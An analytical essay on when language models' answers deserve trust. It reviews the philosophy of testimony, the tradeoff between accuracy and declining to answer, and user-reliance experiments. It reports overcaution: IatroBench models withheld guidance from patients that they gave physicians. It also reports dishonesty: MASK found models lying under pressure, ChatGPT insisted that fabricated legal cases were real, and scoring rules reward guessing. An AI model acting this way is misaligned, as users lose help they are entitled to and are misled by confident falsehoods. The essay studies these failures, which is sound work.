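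Pritchard reaches the same conclusion through an argument about belief. He argues that a trustworthy informant must at least present what she believes to be true, and that generative AI cannot believe or disbelieve its output because it does not understand it. This makes it more like a thermometer than a liar. He leaves open whether some future kind of AI could be a trustworthy informant, and acknowledges that some researchers dispute the claim that generative AI lacks understanding.

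Pritchard then argues that current models do not even deserve the trust people place in objects. He distinguishes reliability from safety, and calls an outcome safe if it could not easily have failed to occur. He would not call a car trustworthy if it started on 99 mornings out of 100 but only just spluttered into life each time. Likewise, someone who concludes from the odds that her lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but she doesn't know it has lost until she reads the result in a good newspaper. Pritchard thinks models are like the car because they are usually right but can easily produce an invented answer. On his view, someone who believes a claim only because a model produced it does not know it, even if it is true.

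The lottery case suggests that knowledge takes more than a high probability of being right, but the argument is weaker as advice about what to trust. Pritchard says that parachutists carry a second parachute for safety, not because the first is unreliable, but probability is enough to explain the practice. If each parachute fails once in 100 jumps and the failures are unrelated, both will fail only once in 10,000. Fragility also differs between questions, since a model could easily get an obscure date wrong but not the capital of Italy. Pritchard's argument therefore supports distrusting the model's answer about the date more than it supports distrusting everything the model produces.

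Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, also denies that chatbots have beliefs in the usual sense, and concludes that they can be neither sincere nor insincere. But he uses a less demanding standard for trust. People believe an online shop's website when it lists an item as out of stock, without thinking the website is sincere. To see whether they could believe a chatbot in the same way, Magnus examines five methods people use to judge claims online: the authority of the source, its style, the plausibility of the claim, the source's record on matters the reader already knows, and agreement with other sources. He finds that most of these fail or mislead when the source is a chatbot, though an absurd claim is still a good reason to reject an answer.

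Magnus objects to judging a chatbot's recall by checking its answers against what the reader already knows. It would be a coincidence if a human expert's competence ran out exactly where the reader's knowledge did, but this is less surprising with a chatbot. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a label that only a handful of papers use, it answered that it had no information. When he first asked about inductive risk, a widely discussed topic related to the thesis, it gave a fairly good answer, then responded to a follow-up question about the thesis with several confident paragraphs that were often terrible. A reader who had checked the first answer would have had more confidence in the second and would have been misled.

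Magnus ran these tests on a 2023 version of ChatGPT, so they don't show how often current models fail. He also doubts that a single accuracy rate for chatbots makes sense, because models change and their answers depend on the topic and the wording. He advises people not to trust a chatbot unless they have a reason they can explain clearly, and a narrower record of accuracy could still be such a reason.

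### Conditions that a machine could meet

In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues treat a language model as a "surrogate expert", a tool that cannot testify but can point people to what real experts have said. Following Jones, they argue that a trustworthy model must not only be competent at that task but also signal what it can and cannot do, so that people can match their trust to its competence. In March 2023, ChatGPT told one of them that Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa in 1815, nearly three centuries after he died, and nothing in the answer marked it as doubtful. They recommend that chatbots link to sources and give confidence scores, and that developers avoid designs that make a program seem like a person. They accept that these changes would make conversations less smooth.

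In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) set three requirements for AI systems that seek out and produce knowledge with little supervision. The first is demonstrable competence, which includes factual recall but also the ability to judge evidence and tell settled facts from speculation. The second is falsifiability, meaning that the system lays out its reasoning, and the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold, so that others can check it. The third is that the system behaves as an intellectually virtuous person would, by avoiding false statements, admitting the limits of its knowledge and revising its conclusions when the evidence changes.

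Marchal and colleagues avoid the dispute about machine belief by taking a functionalist view. On this view, a system that reliably behaves in these ways does the same job as an honest person, whatever its internal states. Baier would probably have called this reliance on a dependable habit, like Kant's neighbours' reliance on him. The disagreement is mostly about what the word "trust" should cover. A philosopher who thinks people can rely on machines but not trust them still has a reason to prefer a machine that admits its limits.

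The most detailed account comes from Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*. They ask when a professional, such as a lawyer or a doctor, has adequate grounds to rely on a particular output, and they set three conditions:

- **Epistemic humility.** The system shows where its competence ends, tells the user what to do about it, and keeps the warning in place when the user presses for confirmation.
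- **Epistemic access.** The user can find out what evidence supports a claim and how strongly, and can challenge the claim if the evidence is poor.
- **Resistance to epistemic injustice.** The system does not discount people's knowledge or their need for information because of who they are.

Karnatak and colleagues consider all three necessary and hold that a high score on one cannot make up for failure on another. A system could report all its uncertainty and still give users no way to check its claims.

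The conditions presuppose accuracy because Karnatak and colleagues derive them from the idea that a trustworthy informant is competent and responds to the needs of her audience. Accuracy is the basic part of competence, and they take it as given. Humility, the ability to recognise the limits of that accuracy, is a further part. Access and resistance to injustice come from responding to the audience. Without accuracy, the conditions would be too easy to meet. A program that invented all its answers and marked each one as unverified would meet the humility condition, but nobody should rely on it.

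Karnatak and colleagues apply the concept of humility to *Mata v. Avianca*, an American lawsuit in which two lawyers submitted a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. When one lawyer asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT said they were. Karnatak and colleagues count this false answer as a separate failure from inventing the cases, since a model could mark its first answer as doubtful and still drop the warning when questioned. A test that scores only first answers would miss the second failure.

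Access can fail even when a system looks up its answers. Karnatak and colleagues cite tests of three legal research tools, which made invented or unsupported claims in response to between 17% and 33% of queries. Some of these answers cited a real case that did not support the claim. A lawyer can reject an invented case when she can't find it, but to catch a misused one she has to read it and work out what the court decided.

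All three conditions may be necessary for a legal filing, but everyday questions don't require all of them. Someone who learns the capital of Italy from a printed atlas has good grounds for her belief, although the atlas gives no evidence and she cannot argue with it. Karnatak and colleagues limit the framework to high-stakes settings. Even there, they do not specify how much humility or access is enough, so the framework is more useful for identifying failures than for certifying that a system has passed.

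### Answering fewer questions and making fewer mistakes

For example, two sources might be asked the same 100 questions. Source A answers all of them and gets 80 right. Source B answers 60, gets 57 right and declines the other 40. A recalls more facts, but 20% of its answers are wrong, compared with 5% of B's.

Which source is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each right answer earns 1 point, each declined question earns 0, and each wrong answer loses k points, A scores 80 − 20k and B scores 57 − 3k. The two scores are equal when k is 23/17, or about 1.35.

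| Cost of a wrong answer (k) | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 57 |
| 1 | 60 | 54 |
| 4 | 0 | 45 |
| 9 | −100 | 30 |

A is the better choice for a pub quiz, where a wrong answer is no worse than a blank, and for a historian who wants leads and will check each one in an archive. B is better for a nurse who needs the maximum dose of a drug, because a mistake is far worse than having to ask someone else.

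The table undervalues B's declined questions by treating them as worthless. Someone who gets no answer can often look it up. Suppose that doing so always gives the right answer but takes time and effort equivalent to c points. B's 40 declined questions are then worth 40(1 − c), and its total becomes 97 − 40c − 3k. Even when wrong answers carry no extra penalty, B beats A as long as c is below 0.425. Users don't look up the questions A gets wrong, because they can't tell its wrong answers from its right ones.

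B is therefore the better source for most factual questions that a user cannot check as she goes. The theories that require more than accuracy for trust also support this conclusion. In one of Baier's examples, we ask a stranger for directions in a foreign city, and we trust him to direct us properly or to tell us if he doesn't know. On the assurance theory, if A were a person, even some of A's right answers would be faulty, because A would have vouched for guesses.

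But B's advantage comes from separating likely answers from unlikely ones, and a source can do that without declining any questions. Suppose A correctly answers 57 of the 60 questions that B answers, and 23 of the 40 that B declines. If A marked those 40 answers as doubtful, a user could treat the unmarked answers as 95% likely to be true and the marked ones as 57.5% likely. Under the accuracy view's squared penalty for misplaced confidence, the user's average penalty would fall from 0.16 to about 0.13, with no change in A's answers. The user could also ignore the marked answers and have exactly what B offers. A with honest marks is therefore better than B for every use if the user pays attention to the marks, though whether people do is a separate question.

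A system can also decline so many questions that it is of little use, even if it is seldom wrong. Karnatak and colleagues describe AVA-AI, which answers professionals' questions from a collection of reports. When the collection held about 50 reports, the system declined between 40% and 70% of questions, and users took this to mean it was not very capable. After the collection grew to more than 4,000 World Bank reports, the rate fell below 10%, and users could read a refusal as a sign that the evidence was lacking.

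### Whether good recall brings knowledge of limits

A model with better recall is not necessarily better at recognising what it doesn't know, so a recall score cannot stand in for both. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, explains why. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. The paper shows that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should be expected to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

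Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but most tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has one chance in 365 of a point, while a model that declines has none. Developers who select models by such scores will therefore favour models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in advance that wrong answers lose t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen level of confidence. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

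$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and a model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

Two of OpenAI's own models differed much like A and B. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A ranking by right answers would put o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

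Both of those models have poor recall, so their results do not show whether strong recall would fix the problem. AA-Omniscience, a test that Artificial Analysis published in November 2025, suggests that it does not always. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the best recall of the models tested at the time, answering 53% of questions correctly. But when it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time. That is about 41 wrong answers per 100 questions, and only 6 cases where it declined to answer. Karnatak and colleagues draw a similar lesson from MetaMedQA, a medical test that includes questions with no correct option. Models that did well on standard medical questions did not necessarily identify the questions where the right answer was missing.

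### Whether good recall brings honesty

A model that cannot recognise its limits is not necessarily dishonest. A source is dishonest only if it states something other than what it believes, and Magnus argues that chatbots cannot do this because they have no beliefs. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested for something similar in *The MASK Benchmark*. They asked models factual questions in several neutral ways and, if the answer stayed consistent, treated it as the model's belief. They then asked about the same fact in a situation that put pressure on the model to answer falsely. In one case, the model had instructions to act as a public relations assistant for the organisers of the Fyre Festival, a notorious fraud, and a user asked whether the organisers had cheated their customers.

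The two sets of answers are scored separately for accuracy and honesty. Accuracy is how often the model's neutral answers match the facts, and honesty is how often its answers under pressure avoid contradicting its neutral ones. A model can therefore be inaccurate but honest, if it mistakenly gives the same wrong date in both settings, or accurate but dishonest, if it gives the right date when asked neutrally and a wrong one under pressure.

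Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on about 1,500 examples. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Under pressure, no model gave a plainly honest answer in more than 46% of cases, and the rest were lies or evasions.

The result needs some care, because the models are from 2024 and early 2025 and many of the prompts told them to protect somebody's image. One could argue that the models were playing a part, as an actor does, but an audience knows that an actor is acting, while people who use a company's chatbot usually can't see the company's instructions to it. The findings also weaken Magnus's argument a little. Even if models have no beliefs in the full sense, they give stable answers in some settings and contradict them in others, and that is enough to mislead a user in the way a liar does.

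A model can also omit information that it is able to give. IatroBench, a 2026 test that Karnatak and colleagues discuss, covers 60 medical scenarios and six leading models. For 22 of the scenarios, the researcher presented the same clinical facts once as a patient's question and once as a physician's. All five models in this comparison gave physicians more complete guidance. In one example, a psychiatrist got detailed advice on safely reducing the dose of a drug, while a patient with the same problem was told to see a professional. In the scenarios, the usual referrals had already failed or were unavailable. On a recall test phrased like a physician's question, the model would get full marks for information that it did not give the patient.

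Karnatak and colleagues see this mainly as a failure to resist epistemic injustice, because the models gave more help to a professional when the medical facts were the same. They accept that a system may treat professionals differently if it does so openly and with justification, and there may be good reasons to give a patient less detail about a dangerous drug. But they also object that the patient can't tell why the answer lacks detail. The model may not have the information, it may have learned in training to withhold it, or a separate filter may have removed it. A patient who is told only "see a doctor" can't tell whether rewording the question would help.

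Models also fail to state facts when nothing suggests they are withholding them. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared what three small open models expressed with what their internal activity contained. For each question, they collected right and wrong answers and measured how often a scoring method ranked a right answer above a wrong one. One method used the probabilities the model gave the answers. Another used a simple classifier trained to pick out right answers from the model's internal activity. The classifier did 40% better on average, in relative terms. For some questions, it ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts.

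A model's parameters can hold a fact that the model can't produce, which complicates the idea of an honest "I don't know". A person who says it while the answer is on the tip of her tongue is being honest, because she has tried and failed to remember it. The same seems fair to say of the model. Hidden knowledge is a limit on recall, so a low recall score doesn't show that a model is concealing anything. It also means that researchers can't establish which facts a model holds from its answers alone, which is a weakness of the method in MASK as well.

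### The accuracy theorist's reply

Someone who thinks trust should depend on accuracy can accept all of this evidence and deny that it supports a second standard. On this view, honesty and calibration matter only because they make answers more reliable. We should believe B's answers more than A's because 95% of B's are true. "I am 90% sure" is a claim that can be more or less accurate, and a well-calibrated source gets such claims right. A model that lies when given a company's instructions is unreliable in that setting, and its accuracy record should include that setting. The MASK results then show only that researchers have tested accuracy on too narrow a range of questions.

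The car salesman is a harder case because all his statements are true. The accuracy theorist can account for him by judging the accuracy of the beliefs listeners end up with instead of the sentences they hear. The customer leaves with a false belief about the car that the salesman could easily have prevented, and the patient in IatroBench leaves without a true belief she needed. With this change, the reply covers nearly every case in which dishonesty harms someone who wants to know the facts. It also explains why the creationist's pupils seem to have lost so little.

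The drawback of this change is that the accuracy that justifies trust is now very different from factual recall. It includes how a source behaves under pressure, what it leaves out and how it expresses uncertainty, and the results from MASK and AA-Omniscience suggest that a high recall score guarantees none of these. A user choosing between chatbots would need the same evidence whether she agreed with Baier or Goldman.

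The reply does not account for responsibility. When cases cited in a *Mata v. Avianca* filing turned out to be invented, the court punished the lawyers and their firm because they had vouched for the filing, which ChatGPT could not do. A more accurate model would have made the mistake less likely, but the lawyers would still have had no one to hold to account. If a developer promised to correct errors and compensate people who relied on them, its customers could trust that commitment in Hawley's sense. The promise would give them reason to believe a particular answer only insofar as having money at stake motivates the company to make its model more accurate.

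## What leads people to trust a language model

Experimenters can measure whether trust depends on accuracy. Psychologists studied trust in human sources for decades before chatbots existed, and they found that people consider accuracy, among other things.

Children start judging informants by their accuracy before they go to school. In experiments that Melissa Koenig, Paul Harris and colleagues published from 2004 onwards, children watched two adults name familiar things. One adult called a ball a ball, and the other called it a shoe. When the adults then gave different names to an object the children had never seen, four-year-olds mostly adopted the name from the adult who had been right. In a 2007 version where both adults could make mistakes, four-year-olds still preferred someone who was right three times in four to someone who was right once in four. Three-year-olds preferred the more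 accurate adult only if that adult had made no mistakes.

These experiments work because the children already know what a ball is called. They would have kept trusting an adult who misnamed only unfamiliar objects. Children also respond to kindness. Landrum, Mills and Johnston found in 2013 that preschoolers tended to believe a nice person with no expertise over a mean expert.

Adults make a similar distinction. In 1951 the American psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students an article on whether a practical nuclear-powered submarine could be built yet. Some students thought the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had written it, and others thought it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Both groups learned its contents equally well, but more students changed their opinion when they thought Oppenheimer was the author. Hovland and colleagues later divided a source's credibility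 into expertise (whether the source is in a position to know the truth) and honesty (whether it is willing to tell it).

Someone using a chatbot has little to judge it by except the developer's name and the text on the screen. Experimenters therefore vary the text and measure how people respond. They usually measure reliance by how often people's final answers match the model's, and trust by asking people how much they trust it. Much of the text in these experiments came from older models. This matters less than it would in a test of the models themselves, because the experimenters chose which answers would be wrong. However, people's familiarity with chatbots may have changed since then.

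### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. With each question, participants saw an answer from "Theta", an invented language model. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but nobody told the participants this or whether any particular answer was right. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. Participants agreed with Theta at these rates:

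| What came with the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When Theta gave only an answer, people agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The choice of questions seems to explain this. Kim and colleagues wanted questions that participants couldn't answer from memory, so they chose ones that fewer than half of a pilot group had got right. The wrong answer to such a question often looks more plausible than the right one, and people with no other information seem to have judged Theta's answers by how plausible they looked.

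Explanations increased people's agreement with both right and wrong answers. They also made people more confident and much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. A model's explanations may therefore not help users catch its errors, because it can write a fluent paragraph in support of a right or a wrong answer.

Sources worked better, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones when they were shown alone, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people gave the right answer 37.0% of the time if they had opened a source and 24.2% if they were shown sources but didn't open any. Those who opened one may have been more careful to begin with, and even they usually gave the wrong answer. Some participants took the mere presence of links as a sign of credibility.

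### Confident wording

A model's answers can also express uncertainty. In 2024, Kim, Liao and colleagues tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But* with 404 people who answered medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine that was right half the time. For one group, half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems".

People who saw phrases expressing uncertainty agreed with the system 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% for people who saw the same answers without them. They were also more accurate, at 72.8% compared with 63.9%. The researchers assigned the phrases at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The phrases seem to have helped by making people less willing to follow an unreliable system. They would probably have made people less accurate if the system had been right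 95% of the time. Participants without an AI system were the most accurate, at 74.2%, and nearly all of them searched the internet.

The first-person hedges barely changed scores on a trust questionnaire about the system's ability, benevolence and integrity, a division close to Hovland's (3.86 out of 5 with hedges and 3.90 without). But they lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91. A developer who wants people to keep using a product therefore has a reason to leave the hedges out, even when they would help. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects, which could have been due to chance.

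The same phrase can lead people to trust a model more in one language than in another. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in each of their two languages. For each question, they saw only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the model or look the answer up.

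When a reply opened with words of strong certainty, participants relied on the model 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. Japanese speakers hedge more in ordinary conversation, and the models' replies also hedged more in Japanese. The bilingual participants discounted this extra hedging and relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English.

Accuracy did not account for the difference. On a separate multiple-choice test, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 81% in English and 77% in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues multiplied the rate of reliance on confident wording by the share of GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong, which gave 7.5% for English and 11.7% for Japanese. This product is only a rough estimate of how often people would follow a confident mistake, because it combines two different sets of questions and assumes that people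 rely equally on right and wrong answers. Still, it shows how people could rely on a model more in a language where it is slightly less accurate.

People tend to rely even more on a plain statement, such as one that begins "The answer is", than on one that stresses its certainty, so removing the confident phrases wouldn't solve the problem.

### Warmth and the decision to check

In Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne's *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the screen and a web search button below it. The chatbot was wrong on three of the six. Some participants had a neutral chatbot, while others had a warm one that began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further.

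A browser extension recorded that 82 people opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 opened none. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked its answers. People who generally trusted chatbots checked less. They did better than others when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, so their trust did not affect their overall accuracy across the six questions.

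Searching the web did not measurably improve accuracy either, although consulting another AI source did. Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which search results tend to mislead, such as which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The answer is the Champawat tigress, but many pages about deadly animals name the mosquito. Searching would probably help more with ordinary questions.

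Yazan and colleagues report that warmth increased agreement with wrong answers, roughly doubling the odds by their estimate. The estimated effect for right answers was almost as large but narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057, compared with 0.030 for wrong answers). A simpler reading is that warmth makes people more willing to agree with a chatbot whether it is right or wrong, much as the preschoolers sided with the nicer person.

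Outside the laboratory, most people check some answers. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 American AI users, of whom 39 never checked answers and 14 always did. Those who checked mostly looked for more information online or read the sources the chatbot provided. Comparing answers from several chatbots was one of the least common methods, so most users rarely see two answers to the same question side by side.

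### When answers visibly conflict

In an experiment published in 2024, each of 252 people read one, two or three passages that ChatGPT had written about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. People who saw passages with conflicting answers rated the AI's ability lower. They also did better on a short comprehension test, and several said the conflict had made them stop and think.

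The evidence that conflicting passages improve comprehension is weaker than the evidence that they lower confidence in the AI. On average, people who read conflicting passages scored about the same as people who read consistent ones. A gain appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as how many of the passages were right, and only when people read two passages rather than three.

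Before reading anything, participants had guessed the answer, and the researchers recorded how many changed their minds. Among those whose guess differed from the AI's answer:

| Passages they read | Switched to the AI's answer |
|---|---|
| One | 14 of 15 |
| Two or three, all agreeing | 40 of 42 |
| Three, with one dissenting | 38 of 54 (to the majority's answer) |

A single passage persuaded nearly everyone, so further passages that agreed with it could add almost nothing. A passage that disagreed had a large effect. People also switched to wrong answers as readily as to right ones. Of 19 people who had guessed the United Kingdom and then read only passages naming Germany, 18 switched to Germany. Some may not have believed the new answer, because they were taking a reading test and may just have reported what the passages stated. The numbers are also small and come from one question.

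In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people, nearly all graduate students, ten answers from GPT-4 to the same question. Ratings of trust did not change significantly, which is unsurprising with so few people. But in interviews, some participants treated agreement among the answers as evidence. One said the system seemed reliable because the answers were "all pretty similar". Another expected to trust the model less if its answers to an obscure question disagreed, but also thought that a variety of answers made it look knowledgeable.

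One of the questions was a riddle that shows the danger of relying on the most common answer. Keira and Clarissa both have brothers. Keira is the oldest child in her family and Clarissa is the youngest in hers, so Clarissa must have an elder brother and Keira can't. In one set of ten answers, eight wrongly named Keira.

A single answer can also contradict itself, as three wrong answers did in Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment. One of Theta's explanations put more than two-thirds of South America's population in Brazil, but gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still agreed with these three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions arose by chance, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. None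 of the right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would also reject a right answer for this reason.

### Answers in two languages

Bilingual users could run a similar check by asking the same question in both their languages. No experiment seems to have tested how this affects their trust. Rathi and colleagues' study came close, but its participants saw different questions in each language and never a complete answer. *Mind the Gap!* (2025) studies people who use multilingual models to write persuasive texts rather than to check facts.

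*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) describes how a chatbot may treat the language of a question as a clue to the user's country and give clear advice about the wrong country's taxes or benefits. The user then has to notice the mismatch, which is hardest for people who don't know the local system well. But the researchers studied only the chatbots' answers and left measuring how much users rely on them to future work.

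Many bilingual people may use only one language with AI systems, and so never see that a model answers differently in another. In *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people find out whether they are talking to an AI, most participants whose main language was Hindi reported using English with AI systems, while Spanish speakers reported using Spanish.

The experiments in one language suggest that people would trust a model less if they saw its answers conflict between languages, and would be reassured if the answers agreed. This is a guess, because bilingual users can explain a conflict in ways that other users can't. They might blame the translation, assume that the right answer depends on the country, or believe the answer in the language they consider better for the subject. A test would need to show bilingual people pairs of full answers, some matching and some not, and include matching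 pairs that are wrong. Without wrong matching pairs, the results could not show whether people were responding sensibly to evidence or habitually believing whatever is repeated.

### Before and after people learn the truth

Warren and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether trust follows accuracy. They showed 5,151 American AI users a single exchange with a chatbot about a simple physics problem, the dose of a blood pressure drug, or how to care for a snake plant. Some people saw a right answer and others a wrong one, such as advice to water the plant every day. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether its answer was right, and rated it again.

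Before people learned whether an answer was right, they rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and wrong answers at 3.63. Trust was 0.084 standard deviations higher among those who had seen a right answer. A randomly chosen person from that group would report more trust than one from the other group only about 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

The researchers labeled some answers as high or low confidence, regardless of whether the answers were right. Among people who saw these labels, high confidence raised the accuracy rating from 3.62 to 3.77. Being right raised it by the same amount. In interviews, eight other users disagreed about what such labels meant. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while one thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer.

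After people learned whether the answers were right, the difference in trust between right and wrong answers grew to 1.935 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen trust rating for a right answer would be higher than one for a wrong answer about 91% of the time. The effect of the confidence signs and source labels on trust disappeared. Among people who had seen a sign of confidence, trust rose by 0.45 points on the five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong.

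The second rating probably exaggerates how strongly people react in everyday life. Participants had seen only one answer from the chatbot, and the researchers told them whether it was right before asking them to rate the chatbot with that in mind. Regular users can weigh one mistake against many other answers. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about invented answers from ChatGPT. Of those who used such systems, 49% reported no change in trust, 20% a minor drop and 31% a significant loss. Some of those who reported no change had been sceptical from the start. Some participants lost trust only when the survey showed them an example of an invented answer, which suggests that they had not noticed any before. Several trusted the answers less when more was at stake. One trusted them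 completely when a mistake didn't matter and 70–80% when it did.

People's trust responds far more to the errors they notice than to the ones they miss, which limits how closely it can match the accuracy of a model's recall. Suppose one model gets 20 of a user's 100 questions wrong and another gets 4 wrong, and she notices 2 mistakes from each. She has the same reason to trust both, although the first is wrong five times as often. She is most likely to notice a mistake about her own job or home town, or one with quick consequences, such as a wrong opening time for a shop. She may never discover mistakes about obscure facts, and her trust in those answers will depend on how plausible, confident and friendly they are.

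## The case that agreement across languages supports an answer

Someone who can't check a chatbot's answer can still ask the question again in another language. If a chatbot answers in English, Finnish and Swahili that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, most people would feel surer of the date than if they had asked only in English. They would reason the same way about witnesses. One stranger who says that a red van hit a cyclist may be mistaken, but if three strangers who have never met all say it was a red van, it is hard to see how they could all have made the same mistake.

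Agreement across languages may support an answer much as agreement between separate witnesses does. Finnish and Swahili web pages mostly have different authors, and the same question asked in each language reaches the model as a different string of tokens. A mistake caused by one misleading Finnish page, or by an odd phrase in the Finnish question, should not normally recur in Swahili.

### Why independent sources seldom share a mistake

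Suppose a question has one right answer and m wrong ones. Each of two reports is right with probability r and gives each wrong answer with probability (1 − r)/m. Suppose also that the reports are independent given the right answer.

Two reports are then both right with probability r². They both give one particular wrong answer with probability ((1 − r)/m)². There are m wrong answers they could share, so the total probability of a shared error is (1 − r)²/m. The probability that two matching reports are right is therefore

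$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{two agree}) = \frac{r^2}{r^2 + (1-r)^2/m}.$$

With r at 0.6 and m at 9, both reports are right on 36% of questions and share an error on 1.8%, so about 95% of the answers they agree on are right. If a third report agrees, that share rises to 99.6%. Each further matching report multiplies the odds that the answer is right by mr/(1 − r), which is 13.5 here. The odds rise from 1.5 to 1 with one report to about 20 to 1 with two and 273 to 1 with three.

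Agreement can help even when a source is usually wrong. The best model in Afolabi and colleagues' study got 26% of questions on African official statistics right. If a source with that accuracy gave two independent answers to each question, and each question had nine equally likely wrong answers, the two would match on only 13% of questions, but 53% of the matching answers would be true. If three independent answers matched, 78% of the matching answers would be true.

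These figures assume that the reports are independent, which they may not be when one model answers in several languages. They also assume that errors are evenly spread, but people often make the same mistake. Many who don't know the capital of Australia will say Sydney. If half of all errors fall on one tempting answer and the rest are evenly spread, two matching reports with r at 0.6 are right 89% of the time, not 95%. The calculation also treats all ten answers as equally likely beforehand. An answer that was unlikely beforehand needs more support, as Hume argued about miracles.

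### What detail adds

Agreement is worth much less on a yes-or-no question. There is only one wrong answer, so two sources that are both wrong must agree with each other. If each report is right 60% of the time, matching reports are right this often:

| Possible wrong answers | Two reports agree | Three reports agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (yes or no) | 69% | 77% |
| 3 | 87% | 97% |
| 9 | 95% | 99.6% |
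| 99 | 99.6% | 99.997% |

If each source is right 60% of the time, it would take eight matching yes-or-no reports to pass 95%. Part of the difference is that 60% accuracy is a better performance on a question with more possible answers. On yes-or-no questions, it is only a little better than a coin flip.

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the same explanation in 1946, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes. False witnesses can choose from a very large number of stories. If several chose the same one by chance, it would be like drawing repeatedly from a huge pile of marbles and getting the only white one each time.

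A user comparing answers across languages should therefore ask when the bridge opened, not whether it opened in 1932. If the answers agree on 19 March 1932, they also support the vaguer claim that it opened in 1932, which is at least as probable as the full date.

Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, distinguishes how fully reports agree from how striking their agreement is. Suppose two witnesses to a robbery both name Steve, while two others both say it was Steve, Martin or David. Each pair agrees completely, but the agreement on Steve alone is more striking. The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji's measure captures this difference by dividing the probability that all the claims are true by the product of their separate probabilities. For two identical claims with prior probability a, this is a/a², or 1/a. With ten equally likely suspects, agreement on Steve scores 10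 and agreement on the list of three scores 3.3.

### Whether agreement can create credibility

Lewis thought that agreement could make a story highly probable even if each witness was fairly unreliable, as long as each report had some credibility of its own. Laurence BonJour rejected this condition in a 1985 book defending coherentism, the theory that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. He argued that if enough independent witnesses agree, truth-telling becomes the only available explanation, even if "all the witnesses are known to be habitual liars".

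In 1997 Michael Huemer published a proof that supports Lewis, and Olsson later gave a more general one. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, sets out its conditions. Let A be a claim, and let W<sub>1</sub> and W<sub>2</sub> be two witnesses' reports that A is true. If neither report alone changes the probability of A, and the reports are independent once we fix whether A is true, then

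$$P(A \mid W_1, W_2) = P(A).$$

A report leaves the probability of A unchanged only if the witness is as likely to make it when A is false as when A is true. Two independent reports of this kind are also equally likely in both cases, so their agreement is no better evidence for A than two matching coin flips. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann therefore require sources to be more likely to report a claim when it is true than when it is false.

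The formula for matching reports gives the same result. With ten possible answers, a source that guesses is right 10% of the time, so the multiplier mr/(1 − r) is 9 × 0.1/0.9, which is 1. If twenty witnesses who were guessing all named the same one of ten suspects, the probability of his guilt would still be 10%.

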